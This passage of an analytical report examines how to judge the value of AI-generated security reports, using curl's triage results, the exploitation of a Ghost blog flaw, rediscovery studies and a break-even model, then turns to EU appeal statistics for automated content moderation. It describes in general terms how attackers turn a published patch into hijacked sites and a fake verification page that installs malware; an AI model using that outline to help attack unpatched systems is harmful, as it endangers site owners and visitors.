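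curl also shows what happens to an AI's own verdicts. In May 2026 the team received a scan by Mythos Preview with five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After some hours of work, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, they agreed with one of the five and rated it low. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already covers, and the last was an ordinary bug. The scan also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms, and Stenberg was glad to have them. He saw no sign that Mythos was much better than earlier AI tools, which had already led to between two and three hundred fixes. But those fixes had also removed the easier bugs, so one scan of unusually well-tested code is a weak test of the model.

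A larger batch arrived on 5 November, when Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that curl had signed up for, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

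The last of these had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

About 91% of the findings pointed to a real problem, close to the 94.2% that Anthropic's reviewers found across all projects. But the maintainers considered only 11% to be vulnerabilities. A developer could truthfully quote either number for the same batch of reports. The 11% isn't quite comparable with the 15 to 16% from the spring, because the team had since become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

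A confirmed rate counts every flaw equally, however severe. In September a researcher at Anthropic, also using OSS Scanner, reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a machine uploading a file to it. The curl team confirmed it within hours. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the flaw was serious enough to bring the next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October. He thought a successful attack was unlikely because it required so many conditions, but he still rated the flaw high, a rating curl had given only twice since 2021. That report may have been worth more to curl's users than all 45 reports in November.

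### The cost of a verdict

Someone has to do this judging. In July 2025, Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that each report occupied three or four people for perhaps 30 minutes each, and sometimes for up to three hours. That is between 1.5 and 12 hours of work per report. Dividing by the confirmed rate gives the work per confirmed flaw:

| Confirmed rate | Reports per confirmed flaw | Hours, at 1.5 per report | Hours, at 12 per report |
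|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 30 | 240 |
| 15.5% | 6.5 | 10 | 77 |

The last column assumes that every report takes four people three hours, so the usual time spent in 2025 was probably well below the figure shown. If the time per report stayed the same, maintainers spent about a third as much time per confirmed flaw in 2026 as in 2025, but their total work doubled because the number of reports did.

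The time per report has probably changed. Nonsense is often quick to reject, while a long and technically correct report can take an expert much longer, even if the expert ends up rejecting it too. In the October slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) puts the work at "hours to days per issue" and adds that better reports take more time. If the average report now takes about three times as long as in 2025, maintainers spend as much time per confirmed flaw as they did when most reports were junk.

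However, many of the rejected reports are still useful. About 43% of the reports curl received earlier in 2026 described a real bug that was not a vulnerability. If these bugs are included, the team reviewed fewer than two reports on average for each problem worth fixing, or between 3 and 21 hours of work by the 2025 estimate.

Stenberg works on curl full time, but in 2025 he wrote that some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it, and one difficult report could take all three. By May 2026 curl was getting more than one report a day, and he wrote that his wife had begun to worry about how much he worked. He asked companies for funding in the same post, so he had a reason to emphasize the burden, but the team's later decisions suggest that it was real.

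In July 2026 curl accepted no vulnerability reports. Stenberg described the month as a relief, and the maintainers used it to review waiting contributions, improve the documentation and take holidays. The reports had been displacing that work, which a count of confirmed flaws doesn't measure. Stenberg didn't know whether attackers had gained from the pause but said he would be surprised if they had.

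The decision to handle lesser flaws in public was another response to the load. Stenberg concedes that it gives attackers slightly longer to use these flaws before users, who never see the reports, get the fix. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel's maintainers now also handle bugs found by AI in public, on the grounds that several people tend to find the same ones and secrecy only delays the fix.

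### A real flaw that endangers nobody

Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, argues that curl should not ignore AI security reports, because they are "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy" and leaving real vulnerabilities open would betray curl's users. But he thinks that fixing some confirmed flaws protects no one. AI models try strange combinations of curl's options until something unexpected happens, and in many cases no real program would ever use that combination. Stenberg would like to turn more of these reports away, but if curl refuses a CVE number for a genuine vulnerability, the finder can appeal and someone else will issue one. The maintainers then have to write an advisory, and companies around the world have to act on it.

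Maintainers' verdicts are good evidence about the reports because they come from experts, they cover bad reports as well as good ones, and at curl other people can check them. But they are the recipients' judgements, and they don't establish whether someone else would soon have found the flaw, whether users installed the fix, or whether any attacker would have tried to exploit it.

A patch is somewhat better evidence than a confirmation, because a busy maintainer has to think the flaw is worth her time, but it has the same gaps. Suppose a maintainer confirms two flaws on the same day and fixes both within a week. One needs a combination of settings that nobody uses. The other lets anyone on the internet take over a server, and half the servers never get the update. Each counts as one confirmed report and one patch. Only records of what attackers did next would show the difference.

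## Attacks after a fix is published

Ghost is an open-source program for running blogs and newsletters. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to find a critical flaw in it, and Ghost's maintainers released a fix within about a day. Three months later, attackers had used the same flaw to hijack more than 700 websites.

The flaw, CVE-2026-26980, let anyone read a site's entire database without logging in, including administrator keys that can be used to rewrite every article on the site. The public advisory, OSV's *GHSA-w52v-v783-gw97* (2026), lists versions 3.24.0 to 6.19.0 as affected. Carlini told the maintainers by email that a language model had found the bug and that he had checked it by hand. Anthropic's ledger entry for the finding, *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost* (2026), reproduces the email and shows that Claude and the maintainers both rated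 the flaw critical. By the measures maintainers can provide, Carlini's report was about as good as a security report gets.

### From the report to the hijacked sites

XLab, a research group at the Chinese security company Qianxin, traced the attacks in *Ghost CMS Mass Compromised via CVE-2026-26980, Now Fueling ClickFix Attacks* (2026). The timeline combines XLab's dates with those in the ledger and the advisory.

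| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 February | Carlini reports the flaw and Ghost acknowledges it |
| 16 February | Ghost releases the fix |
| 18 February | Ghost's advisory makes the flaw public |
| 23 April | An outside analyst describes an attack on the Harvard International Review, the earliest dated infection XLab cites |
| 7 May | XLab notices the attacks on a client's site |
| 10 May | XLab has found 156 hijacked sites and starts warning their owners |
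| 16 May | The attackers switch to a new web address and to working malware |
| 17 May | XLab has found more than 700 hijacked sites and a second group of attackers |

The attackers stole a site's administrator key and used it to add a hidden script to the site's articles. Visitors then saw a fake "Verify you are human" page with instructions to paste a command into Windows. The program this installed was harmless in early May, which XLab takes to mean that the attackers were testing. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, then blocked the attackers' first address, which probably spared some visitors. From 16 May the command installed malware that checked a remote server for instructions every 30 seconds. XLab counted the hijacked sites but not the visitors who ran the command.

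It is unclear how soon the attacks began. SecurityWeek's *Ghost CMS Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Over 700 Websites* (2026) reports that one file used in the attacks has a creation date of 16 February, the day of the fix. This is weak evidence because attackers can fake such dates. The file also only downloads and starts another program, so its makers could have built it for a different purpose. Another of the attackers' files is dated 11 February, before Carlini had written to Ghost. The earliest infection with a known date came 64 days after the advisory.

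### What attackers can learn from a fix

Before a fix comes out, an attacker has to search a whole program for a mistake that may not exist. Afterwards, she can compare the old and new versions to see which lines the maintainers changed. In open-source software, anyone can read the change, often with a note on its purpose. She can then find the flaw in the old code, test an attack on her own copy, and scan the web for sites that still run the old version.

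The important change in Ghost's fix was to one short function. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-26980* (2026), an AI-generated page in a security company's database, shows the faulty line beside its replacement. Owners who could not update at once needed the advisory's description of which web requests to block, but it also showed attackers what kind of request to send. SonicWall, another security company, later counted two publicly available programs that demonstrated the attack.

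Anthropic published its detailed account of the flaw on 3 June, after the attacks, so these attackers did not learn about it from that account. Nobody has shown where they learned about the flaw. The fix and the advisory are the most likely sources, since the flaw had been in Ghost through several major versions and the known attacks all came after the fix and advisory were published.

AI probably makes this kind of learning easier. Douglas Bagnall, a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, wrote in a mailing-list discussion that language models make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an attack. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026), he concludes that it has become more important for everyone to patch at the same time, at least if the concern is opportunists with little skill.

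### How fast people install fixes

Companies that host Ghost sites for their customers could patch them when the fix was released. Ghost updated its own hosting service as part of the release, and Spectral Web Services' *If you are on less than Ghost 6.19.1, it's way past time* (2026) reports that at least two other hosts updated immediately. Owners who ran Ghost on their own servers had to install the update themselves. To alert them, Ghost posted on its forum, put a notice on the administration page of affected sites, and had those sites email their owners.

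Many owners still did not update in time. When XLab wrote to the owners of hijacked sites, most did not reply. Nearly half of the sites were personal blogs or other independent sites, and some of their owners may rarely log in. But the victims also included sites connected with Harvard, Oxford and Auburn universities.

Large organisations are also slow to patch. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) summarises Verizon's annual study of data breaches, to which Tenable, a security company, contributed data. The median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to use, and organisations fully fixed only 26% of them. With so few fixed, the 43-day median probably covers only the cases in which someone installed the patch. Tenable sells software for managing such risks and so benefits from alarming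 numbers, but the low rate fits what happened with Ghost.

Attackers often take longer than 43 days to use a published flaw. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), by the VulnCheck researcher who also examined Anthropic's ledger, reports a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and the first known attack, down from 120 in 2025. But the median covers only flaws that attackers eventually used, and for 23% of those the attacks began on or before the day of publication. An organisation that always patched on day 43 would be too late for all of that 23% and for some of the others.

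Installing a fix late may not be enough. Updating Ghost stopped attackers from stealing a key, but a key they already had kept working until the owner replaced it. Some of the hijacked sites may therefore have been running the fixed version. One site, bitsy.ai, removed the first group's script and within a week had one from the second group.

### Who gained and who lost

The report protected hosted sites and sites that updated promptly from any attack on this flaw after mid-February. This helped them only if someone would otherwise have attacked them through it. The protection took them little effort, since hosted customers did nothing and the others installed one update.

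The report may have made things worse for owners who did not update. Their sites had the same flaw before and after 15 February, but afterwards attackers could read about it. XLab's breakdown by industry adds up to 765 compromised sites, less than 0.8% of the more than 100,000 active sites that Ghost's developer counts. The share among self-hosted sites must be higher, and XLab could find only sites with a recognisable script on a public page.

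The visitors had the least say, since they had not chosen Ghost or decided when to update it, and most had probably never heard of it. They were also the attackers' real target. A visitor who pasted the command lost control of her computer, which is probably worse for her than a defaced article is for the site's owner.

To judge whether its report left people better off, a developer has to ask what would have happened to the same owners and visitors if Carlini had found the flaw and told nobody, or had never looked. The owners could have updated, and the attackers committed the crime, but the developer can't answer this question by assigning blame.

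### Rescorla's argument and the chance of rediscovery

Security researchers were arguing about this question long before AI could find vulnerabilities. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) describes the usual reason for looking for flaws, which is that each one found and fixed leaves one fewer for criminals. Rescorla reasoned that if this were so, all the effort should have made software noticeably better, and he did not see clear evidence that it had.

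Rescorla argued that if a well-meaning researcher finds a bug and tells nobody, there is "no reason to believe it will result in any intrusions", because attackers must first find it themselves or learn about it from a disclosure. If they would never have found it, disclosure can only do harm, because some users will always be slow to patch. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* deliberately covers only these immediate costs and benefits. It sets aside the claim that public embarrassment pushes companies to write safer software, for which it found no good data.

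Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, the bugs he found were very often ones that others were likely to find too. Rescorla replied that nobody had studied independent rediscovery enough to settle the matter. Several researchers have since tried to measure it:

| Study | What it examined | Flaws found independently a second time |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment, 2005 | Microsoft security bulletins, 2002 to 2004 | Just under 8% |
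| Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017 | More than 2,600 flaws in browsers, Android and OpenSSL | 12.7% overall, from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android |
| RAND, 2017 | A private collection of secret attack methods | 5.7% within a year |

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, counted bulletins that credited more than one finder, but his 8% rediscovery rate rests on just 14 flaws. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, searched software makers' records for flaws that two different parties had reported. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the second reports came within a month of the first. The paper's first version put the rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox about three percentage points too high, partly because they had counted repeated reports from the same person or from Google's own testing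 machines.

The RAND figure comes from Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, an article about how the US government decides which flaws to keep secret. The rate was below 1% for the first 90 days, but 40% of the flaws became public over the whole period the data covered, so a low yearly rate can add up if a flaw stays in use for a long time. The RAND data may give lower rates because people who collect secret attack methods have reason to prefer flaws that others will miss. Chrome and Android, by contrast, attract many researchers looking for the same rewards.

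Rescorla's argument depends on whether attackers would find the flaw, but none of these estimates measures that directly, because attackers do not report their finds to software makers. A high rate of rediscovery among honest researchers suggests that attackers find the same flaws, but it doesn't show how often.

### Duplicate reports in 2026

With AI, different people can point the same few models at the same code, and maintainers now see far more overlap in the reports they receive. Bagnall estimates that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs at Samba are reported by more than one person. The invalid reports all seemed different to him, which makes sense if every tool can find the same real bug. In the same discussion, Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior Linux kernel developer, wrote that different groups were reporting the same issue within the few days it takes to get a fix into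 the kernel. Linus Torvalds complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things", in a note quoted in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*.

These are impressions from busy people rather than counts. Samba's figure of one third also can't be compared directly with the 12.7% from 2017, because the software is different and nobody measured Samba's rate before AI. But the developers had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and they describe the same thing in two separate projects. One participant in the discussion even argued that maintainers should treat any flaw a language model finds as already public.

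In late August, Garrity counted 18 findings in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, another sign of overlap. The ledger then listed 202 fixed flaws, so for about one in eleven of them, the report came too late to have caused the fix. The true share of findings that others got to first could be higher, because Anthropic may have dropped some from its queue without reporting them. In an earlier case, a company called AISLE found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied the fix well before Anthropic's report.

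Some of the 18 may also result from wrong dates in the ledger. Ghost had a second entry in the ledger, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR · TryGhost/Ghost* (2026), which dated the patch to 18 February and Anthropic's report to 8 May. Going by those dates, Ghost had fixed the flaw on its own. But the advisory thanks Carlini, and Anthropic has since merged the entry into the February one. The surviving entry has a sealing date of 15 February, although the sealed document gives 14 May as its creation date.

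A developer that finds a flaw helps nobody while the flaw goes unreported, and the longer it waits, the more likely attackers are to find the same flaw. In June, Garrity calculated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report its backlog at its pace up to then, and asked how many of those flaws attackers would find in the meantime. Anthropic has sped up since, but its dashboard still shows many more candidates than reports.

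### What silence might have cost

The value of reporting a flaw depends on who else would have found it, and when. If another honest researcher would have reported the Ghost flaw a week later, Anthropic's report got users a fix a week sooner, and most of the good and harm that followed would have happened anyway. If attackers would have found it first, then without the report every Ghost site would have been open to them with no fix available.

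A small calculation shows how the two fit together. Let *R* be the number of sites that attackers hijack after a public fix, and *H* the number they would hijack if they found the flaw before anyone else. Let *p* be the chance that, without the report, attackers find it first, and *q* the chance that another honest researcher does. In the remaining cases nobody finds it and no site falls. Without the report, attackers would hijack *pH + qR* sites on average, and with it they hijack *R*. The report reduces the expected number of hijacked sites if

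**pH > (1 − q)R**

For Ghost, the known value of *R* is 765. The other three are unknown, but one can work out how large *p* would have to be for the report to break even:

| Sites hijacked if attackers find it first (*H*) | Break-even *p* if no other researcher would report it | Break-even *p* if the chance of that is one in three |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 77% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 7.7% | 5.1% |
| 50,000 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

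The values of *H* are guesses. Attackers with an unknown flaw could also have reached hosted sites, which favours a high value. But thousands of sites showing the same fake page would soon have attracted attention, and Ghost would then have fixed the flaw. Attackers might also have preferred to quietly read a few valuable databases, which could do serious harm even though few sites were affected. The calculation counts sites, so it would miss that harm and the harm to visitors.

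If the estimate of 10,000 sites is about right, a 5 to 8% chance that attackers would have found the flaw first is enough to justify the report. A chance at least that high seems likely for a severe flaw in popular software whose code anyone can read, now that attackers have AI tools too. If attackers would have compromised only 1,000 sites, the case is much weaker. The report was probably a good bet, but that judgment weighs actual harm to 765 site owners and their visitors against an estimate of the larger number of sites it may have saved.

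The table also shows why a developer should not simply subtract duplicates from its achievements. If another researcher is more likely to report the flaw, the report matters less, but the break-even point also falls, because the attacks that follow a fix would have come anyway. Whatever makes researchers find the same flaws more often, such as widely available models, probably raises *p* as well. A single finder therefore deserves less credit for each report than in 2004, and keeping a flaw secret has become more dangerous.

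### Counting the flaws that attackers use

Another approach is to measure what share of all AI-found flaws attackers went on to use. Garrity did this for the first half of 2026. He combined his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a database from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which gave him 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI. Attackers are known to have used 14 of them, or 1.3%. The rate for vulnerabilities in general was 1.4% over the same period. Garrity concludes that the data do not suggest AI-found flaws are more likely to attract attacks than others.

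The two percentages are calculated differently. The general rate is the number of flaws newly known to be used in attacks (495, including ones published earlier) divided by the number of new CVEs. The AI rate covers only flaws that AI found, most of them presumably recent. The general rate would be lower if it also covered only recent flaws, so attackers may have used AI-found flaws somewhat more often than others of the same age. With only 14 cases, the underlying AI rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

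The follow-up period was also short. According to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026), Anthropic's Project Glasswing started only in April, and similar programmes at Microsoft and OpenAI started in May. A flaw published in May had been public for at most two months by the end of June, less than the median of 80 days to a known attack. Garrity himself says it is too early to tell how the recent flaws will turn out.

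Some attacks go unnoticed, and the lists of known ones differ. VulnCheck runs decoy servers with real flaws to see what attackers try. In the first half of the year it saw attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, and only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list. Even the Ghost flaw was recorded late. A record in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-26980 (GCVE-0-2026-26980)* (2026) shows that one data provider first saw it exploited on 21 September, four months after XLab had found hundreds of hijacked sites. According to the same record, the flaw was still not on CISA's list.

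Even a complete count with years of follow-up couldn't show how many attacks the reports prevented, because nobody knows how many of the 1,061 flaws attackers would have used if AI had not found them. One would expect an exploitation rate near 1% if maintainers and users fixed dangerous flaws in time, but also if most of the flaws were like the odd combinations of curl options, which no attacker would bother with.

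Garrity had traced 126 published CVEs to Anthropic's findings, and the Ghost flaw was the only one that attackers were known to have used. He would count it as one exploited flaw whether attackers had hijacked one site or 700, and even if reporting it had protected 10,000 other sites. To estimate how many attacks the reports prevented, someone would need to compare these flaws with similar ones that stayed unreported for longer, for instance because a developer had delayed some of its reports at random.

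## Appeals against automated removal of posts and accounts

Users can usually appeal when a platform removes their posts or accounts, so content moderation produces millions of decisions a year on appeals brought by the people affected. The fullest public figures come from the European Union, where a law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), gives users a right to appeal and requires large platforms to publish the results.

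Removals affect both the people who lose a post or an account, like the man with the missing photograph, and the people the platform wants to protect, such as someone who would have fallen for a scam advert or read an insult aimed at her religion. The people protected rarely know it, because the post never reached them. Appeals therefore provide evidence of the harm removals do to people who lose posts or accounts, but not of whether they help anyone else.

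### From classifier to dispute body

A removal and the appeals against it can go through four stages:

1. **Decision.** A *classifier*, a program that has learned from examples, scores how likely a post is to break a rule. If the score is high enough, the platform removes the post without waiting for a person. Less certain cases may go to a human moderator.
2. **Statement of reasons.** The platform tells the user what it did and why. It also files a record, without personal data, in a public database.
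3. **Internal complaint.** The user has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge.
4. **Outside dispute body.** A user who is still unhappy can go to an independent organisation that a national regulator has certified, or to court.

Anyone can access the Digital Services Act's database of statements of reasons, according to the European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms*. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) counted 630 million statements from eight large platforms in the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. In 91% of TikTok's statements, the decisions were marked as fully automated.

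Article 20 of the law, which appears in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, sets the rules on complaints. Platforms must have qualified staff supervise the answers and may not leave them to software alone. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. This lets some of the people whom moderation should protect appeal, but only those who saw the post and reported it.

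Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei count eleven out-of-court dispute bodies in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (2026). All are free to users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Their rulings are not binding, though platforms must engage with them in good faith.

Appeals Centre Europe is one of these bodies, and its *Transparency Report* includes a case much like that of the man with the photograph. In December 2025 a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude. The nipples were blurred, as required by the rules of Meta, which owns Facebook. The Appeals Centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. In the statistics this counts as one reversal, the same as a post restored after an hour.

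### What the reversal figures cover

The *reversal rate* is the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer overturns. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (February 2026) reported a rate of 30% for internal complaints. Users had appealed 165 million decisions, and platforms had reversed almost 50 million.

More detailed figures followed within days. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) announced the first reports in a common format, covering the second half of 2025. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* totals the figures from these reports. Platforms reversed their decisions in 17.7 million (39.1%) of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints and published no outcomes for them.

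The 39% includes online shops, where appeals mostly concern products. The clothing retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5% of appealed decisions, Google Shopping 90.3% and Amazon 67.1%. Without these three, the rate falls to about 35%.

The table compares the complaints with the number of actions each social platform took on its own initiative to enforce its rules, using data that Trujillo and colleagues collected.

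| Platform | Actions (millions) | Complaints per 100 actions | Complaints reversed | Reversals per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 | 6.0 | 46.2% | 2.8 |
| Instagram | 55.9 | 15.5 | 39.9% | 6.2 |
| Facebook | 171.8 | 3.9 | 30.1% | 1.2 |
| YouTube | 78.2 | 9.0 | 9.6% | 0.9 |
| Snapchat | 19.8 | 0.7 | 11.8% | 0.1 |

The ratios are rough because some complaints concern other decisions, such as a refusal to take down a reported post, and because the platforms' own counts don't match. TikTok reported 259 million actions but filed 169 million matching statements in the public database, and Trujillo and colleagues found serious inconsistencies of this kind at all eight platforms they checked.

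YouTube's low rate in the fourth column could mean that its decisions are better, that its reviewers are stricter, or that it receives more hopeless complaints, so the column doesn't show which platform moderates worst. YouTube does seem to think it receives many hopeless complaints, since it suspended users about 1.5 million times in six months for "manifestly unfounded" ones, which the law allows. That was over 90% of all such suspensions by large platforms.

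The design of the complaint form matters too. The Commission provisionally found in October 2025 that people appealing to Facebook or Instagram could not explain their complaint or attach evidence. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), Meta has since promised to add a text box and let people attach up to three files. The promise became binding on 30 November 2026, and Meta has four months to keep it.

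If that finding was right, when Meta reversed a decision in 2025, it had usually reviewed the same post again and reached a different answer. Once users can explain a joke or prove they own a picture, Meta may well reverse more decisions, even if its classifiers make no more mistakes than before.

### How TikTok can be 97.6% right and lose 46% of appeals

TikTok claimed that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. This is the classifier's *precision*, the share of its removals that were justified. But TikTok reversed its original decision in 46.2% of the complaints it decided in the same period.

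Both can be true because precision is a share of all automated removals, while the reversal rate is a share of the removals that users contest. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts with 97.6% precision, so 24,000 removals are wrong. If half of the wronged users appeal, and 1.5% of the other users whose posts were removed do too, the platform receives 12,000 valid appeals and 14,640 invalid ones. It will reverse 45% of the appealed removals, although only 2.4% of all removals were wrong.

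TikTok's precision claim is still hard to reconcile with its removal and reinstatement figures. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* says that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide from October to December 2025, 152.6 million of them automatically, and later reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8%. If 97.6% of the automated removals were correct, they account for at most 3.7 million of the reinstated videos, and about a fifth of the other removals would have to be wrong.

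That is possible, since the harder cases tend to go to people. Appeal reviewers may also be more lenient than the reviewers who measure precision, or the European figure of 97.6% may not hold elsewhere. Instagram has a similar gap. It reports 97% precision, which allows 3 errors per 100 actions, but it reversed about 6 per 100. A platform's precision is therefore a poor estimate of how often its moderation as a whole goes wrong.

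People who need protection have more reason to care about *recall*, the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier catches. Reported recall is 95% or more at Snapchat and X, 52% at Facebook, and 0.15% for ordinary posts on YouTube. These figures are almost certainly not comparable.

TikTok reports 93.8% recall and 91.8% *accuracy*, the share of all the classifier's judgements that were right. If these figures and the 97.6% precision all come from one test, about 96% of the posts in it broke the rules. In a test of 1,000 posts where 964 broke the rules, the classifier would catch 904 of those and miss 60. It would also wrongly flag 22 harmless posts, for a total of 82 mistakes and an accuracy of 91.8%. If fewer of the posts broke the rules, the same recall and precision would produce fewer mistakes and a higher accuracy.

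Yet TikTok removes only about 0.5% of all uploads. TikTok had apparently already caught most of the test posts. If so, its recall figure excludes violations that nobody noticed. Social Media Today describes the same 93.8% as the share of violating content that software handled without human review, which fits this reading.

Facebook's accuracy of nearly 100% and recall of 52%, by contrast, imply that almost every post in its test was harmless. Its recall may look worse partly because its test was more realistic. This reasoning is tentative because some platforms seem to combine results from several tests. For example, no single set of posts could produce the three figures that Snapchat reports.

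The accuracy claims also change in meaning over time. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy on 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025. For the next six months, TikTok reported 91.8% accuracy on about 112 million removals. TikTok very probably changed what it counts when the common format came in, so the drop in accuracy is not evidence that its moderation got worse.

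### What appeals reveal about the error rate

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, users appeal 3% of the removals, and the platform reverses 39% of the removals they appeal. Assume for simplicity that every decision on appeal is correct. There are then 30,000 appeals and 11,700 known errors, and the known errors make up 1.17% of all removals.

The other 970,000 removals could be right or wrong. Let *a* be the share of removals that users appeal, *r* the reversal rate, and *u* the share of unappealed removals that are wrong:

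**Error rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u**

With these numbers, the error rate is 1.17% plus 97% of *u*, and appeals provide no information about *u*.

| Wrong among unappealed removals (*u*) | Error rate for all removals | Wrongly removed posts that stay down |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.17% | 0 |
| 1% | 2.14% | 9,700 |
| 10% | 10.87% | 97,000 |
| 39% | 39% | 378,300 |

People with a good case have more reason to appeal, so it seems fair to assume unappealed removals are wrong no more often than appealed ones. Even then, *u* can be anywhere from 0 to 39%, and the overall error rate anywhere from 1.17% to 39%. The assumption could also fail, for example if the people a platform treats worst don't appeal because they no longer expect a fair hearing. Without the assumption, the upper limit on the overall error rate rises to 98%.

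Collecting more appeals would hardly narrow the range. If users appealed 6% of removals and the platform still reversed 39% of those, the lower limit would double to 2.34% and the upper limit would not change. The maintainers of curl avoid this problem with their confirmed rate because they judge every report they receive.

A *random audit* can estimate the error rate across all removals. The platform picks 1,000 of the million removals at random, and careful reviewers check each one, whether or not anyone complained. Suppose they find 24 errors, or 2.4%. The standard error is √(0.024 × 0.976 / 1,000), or about 0.48 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the true rate is probably between 1.5% and 3.4%.

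These 1,000 reviews narrow the range from 38 percentage points to two, which 30,000 appeals could not do. They also suggest that slightly more than half of the wronged users never got their posts back. If the 2.4% estimate is right, the platform wrongly removed 24,000 posts and restored 11,700.

TikTok's precision figure also implies an error rate of 2.4%. The figure is good evidence about automated removals if it came from an audit like this one. But if TikTok counted a removal as correct whenever nobody successfully appealed, the figure leaves out mistaken removals that were never successfully appealed, as the appeals data do. The phrase "confirmed as correct" could describe either method.

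An audit needs reviewers who agree on what counts as an error, but they often disagree about hate speech or satire. Reviewers also shouldn't see the original decision, since people tend to go along with a judgement they have already been shown.

### Who appeals and who gives up

For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Shagun Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after each had a post removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand why it had happened. Users who had read the community's rules or received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair.

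The survey is old, and Reddit relies heavily on volunteer moderators, so the percentages may not carry over to TikTok or Facebook. But if at least half of moderated users disagree with a removal, most of them must not complain, since the large platforms receive between 1 and 16 complaints per 100 actions. Their disagreement doesn't show that the removals were wrong, because many people who break a rule disagree with the rule itself.

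The 37% are the more worrying group, because someone who does not know which rule she is accused of breaking cannot easily contest the decision and is likely to give up whether or not the platform was wrong. Clear statements of reasons could therefore prevent some appeals by persuading users that the platform was right, and prompt others by showing users what to argue.

People who appeal to outside bodies seem to be those with the most at stake. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes over suspended accounts in June 2025, and these quickly became its most common type. They made up 44% of eligible disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, while removed posts made up 16%. A suspended user may lose years of photographs, contact with friends or an income, whereas a single post is seldom worth filling in a form and waiting two months.

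Very few people take a dispute to an outside body. Large platforms received 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints they decided. Many people who do try find that the body can't help them. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports that User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, turned away 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received.

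The price of an appeal also affects who makes one. Sullivan and colleagues describe a laboratory game that Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran in 2018 and 2019, with some players acting as the platform. The players made more accurate decisions when users could take disputes to an outside judge. The judge's ruling was binding, and users paid a fee, which they got back if they won. The first draft of the DSA copied this arrangement. The final law made rulings non-binding and fees optional, and competition between the dispute bodies then drove the fees to zero. Hungary's body, which had charged about 10 euros, dropped its fee in March 2026.

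Sullivan and colleagues argue that free disputes reward the bodies for quantity over quality. They write from experience with a working group of platforms, which pay for the disputes and would like fewer of them. Still, the game suggests that a refundable fee can improve decisions, though none has been tested on a large scale in the current system.

A fee would also change the reversal rate. It would put off people with weak cases, which raises the rate, but also some people with strong cases and little money, who would be missing from the figures. Reversal rates from bodies that charge different fees can therefore differ even if the platforms' decisions are equally good, so they can't be compared directly.

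### When the platform sends no evidence

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and about 12,400 fell within its scope. Its staff ask the platform for the post in question and check it against the platform's own rules. These are the results where they could do so:

| Kind of dispute | Cases reviewed | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
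| Platform left a reported post up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | Under 150 | 35% |
| All | 2,907 | 59% |

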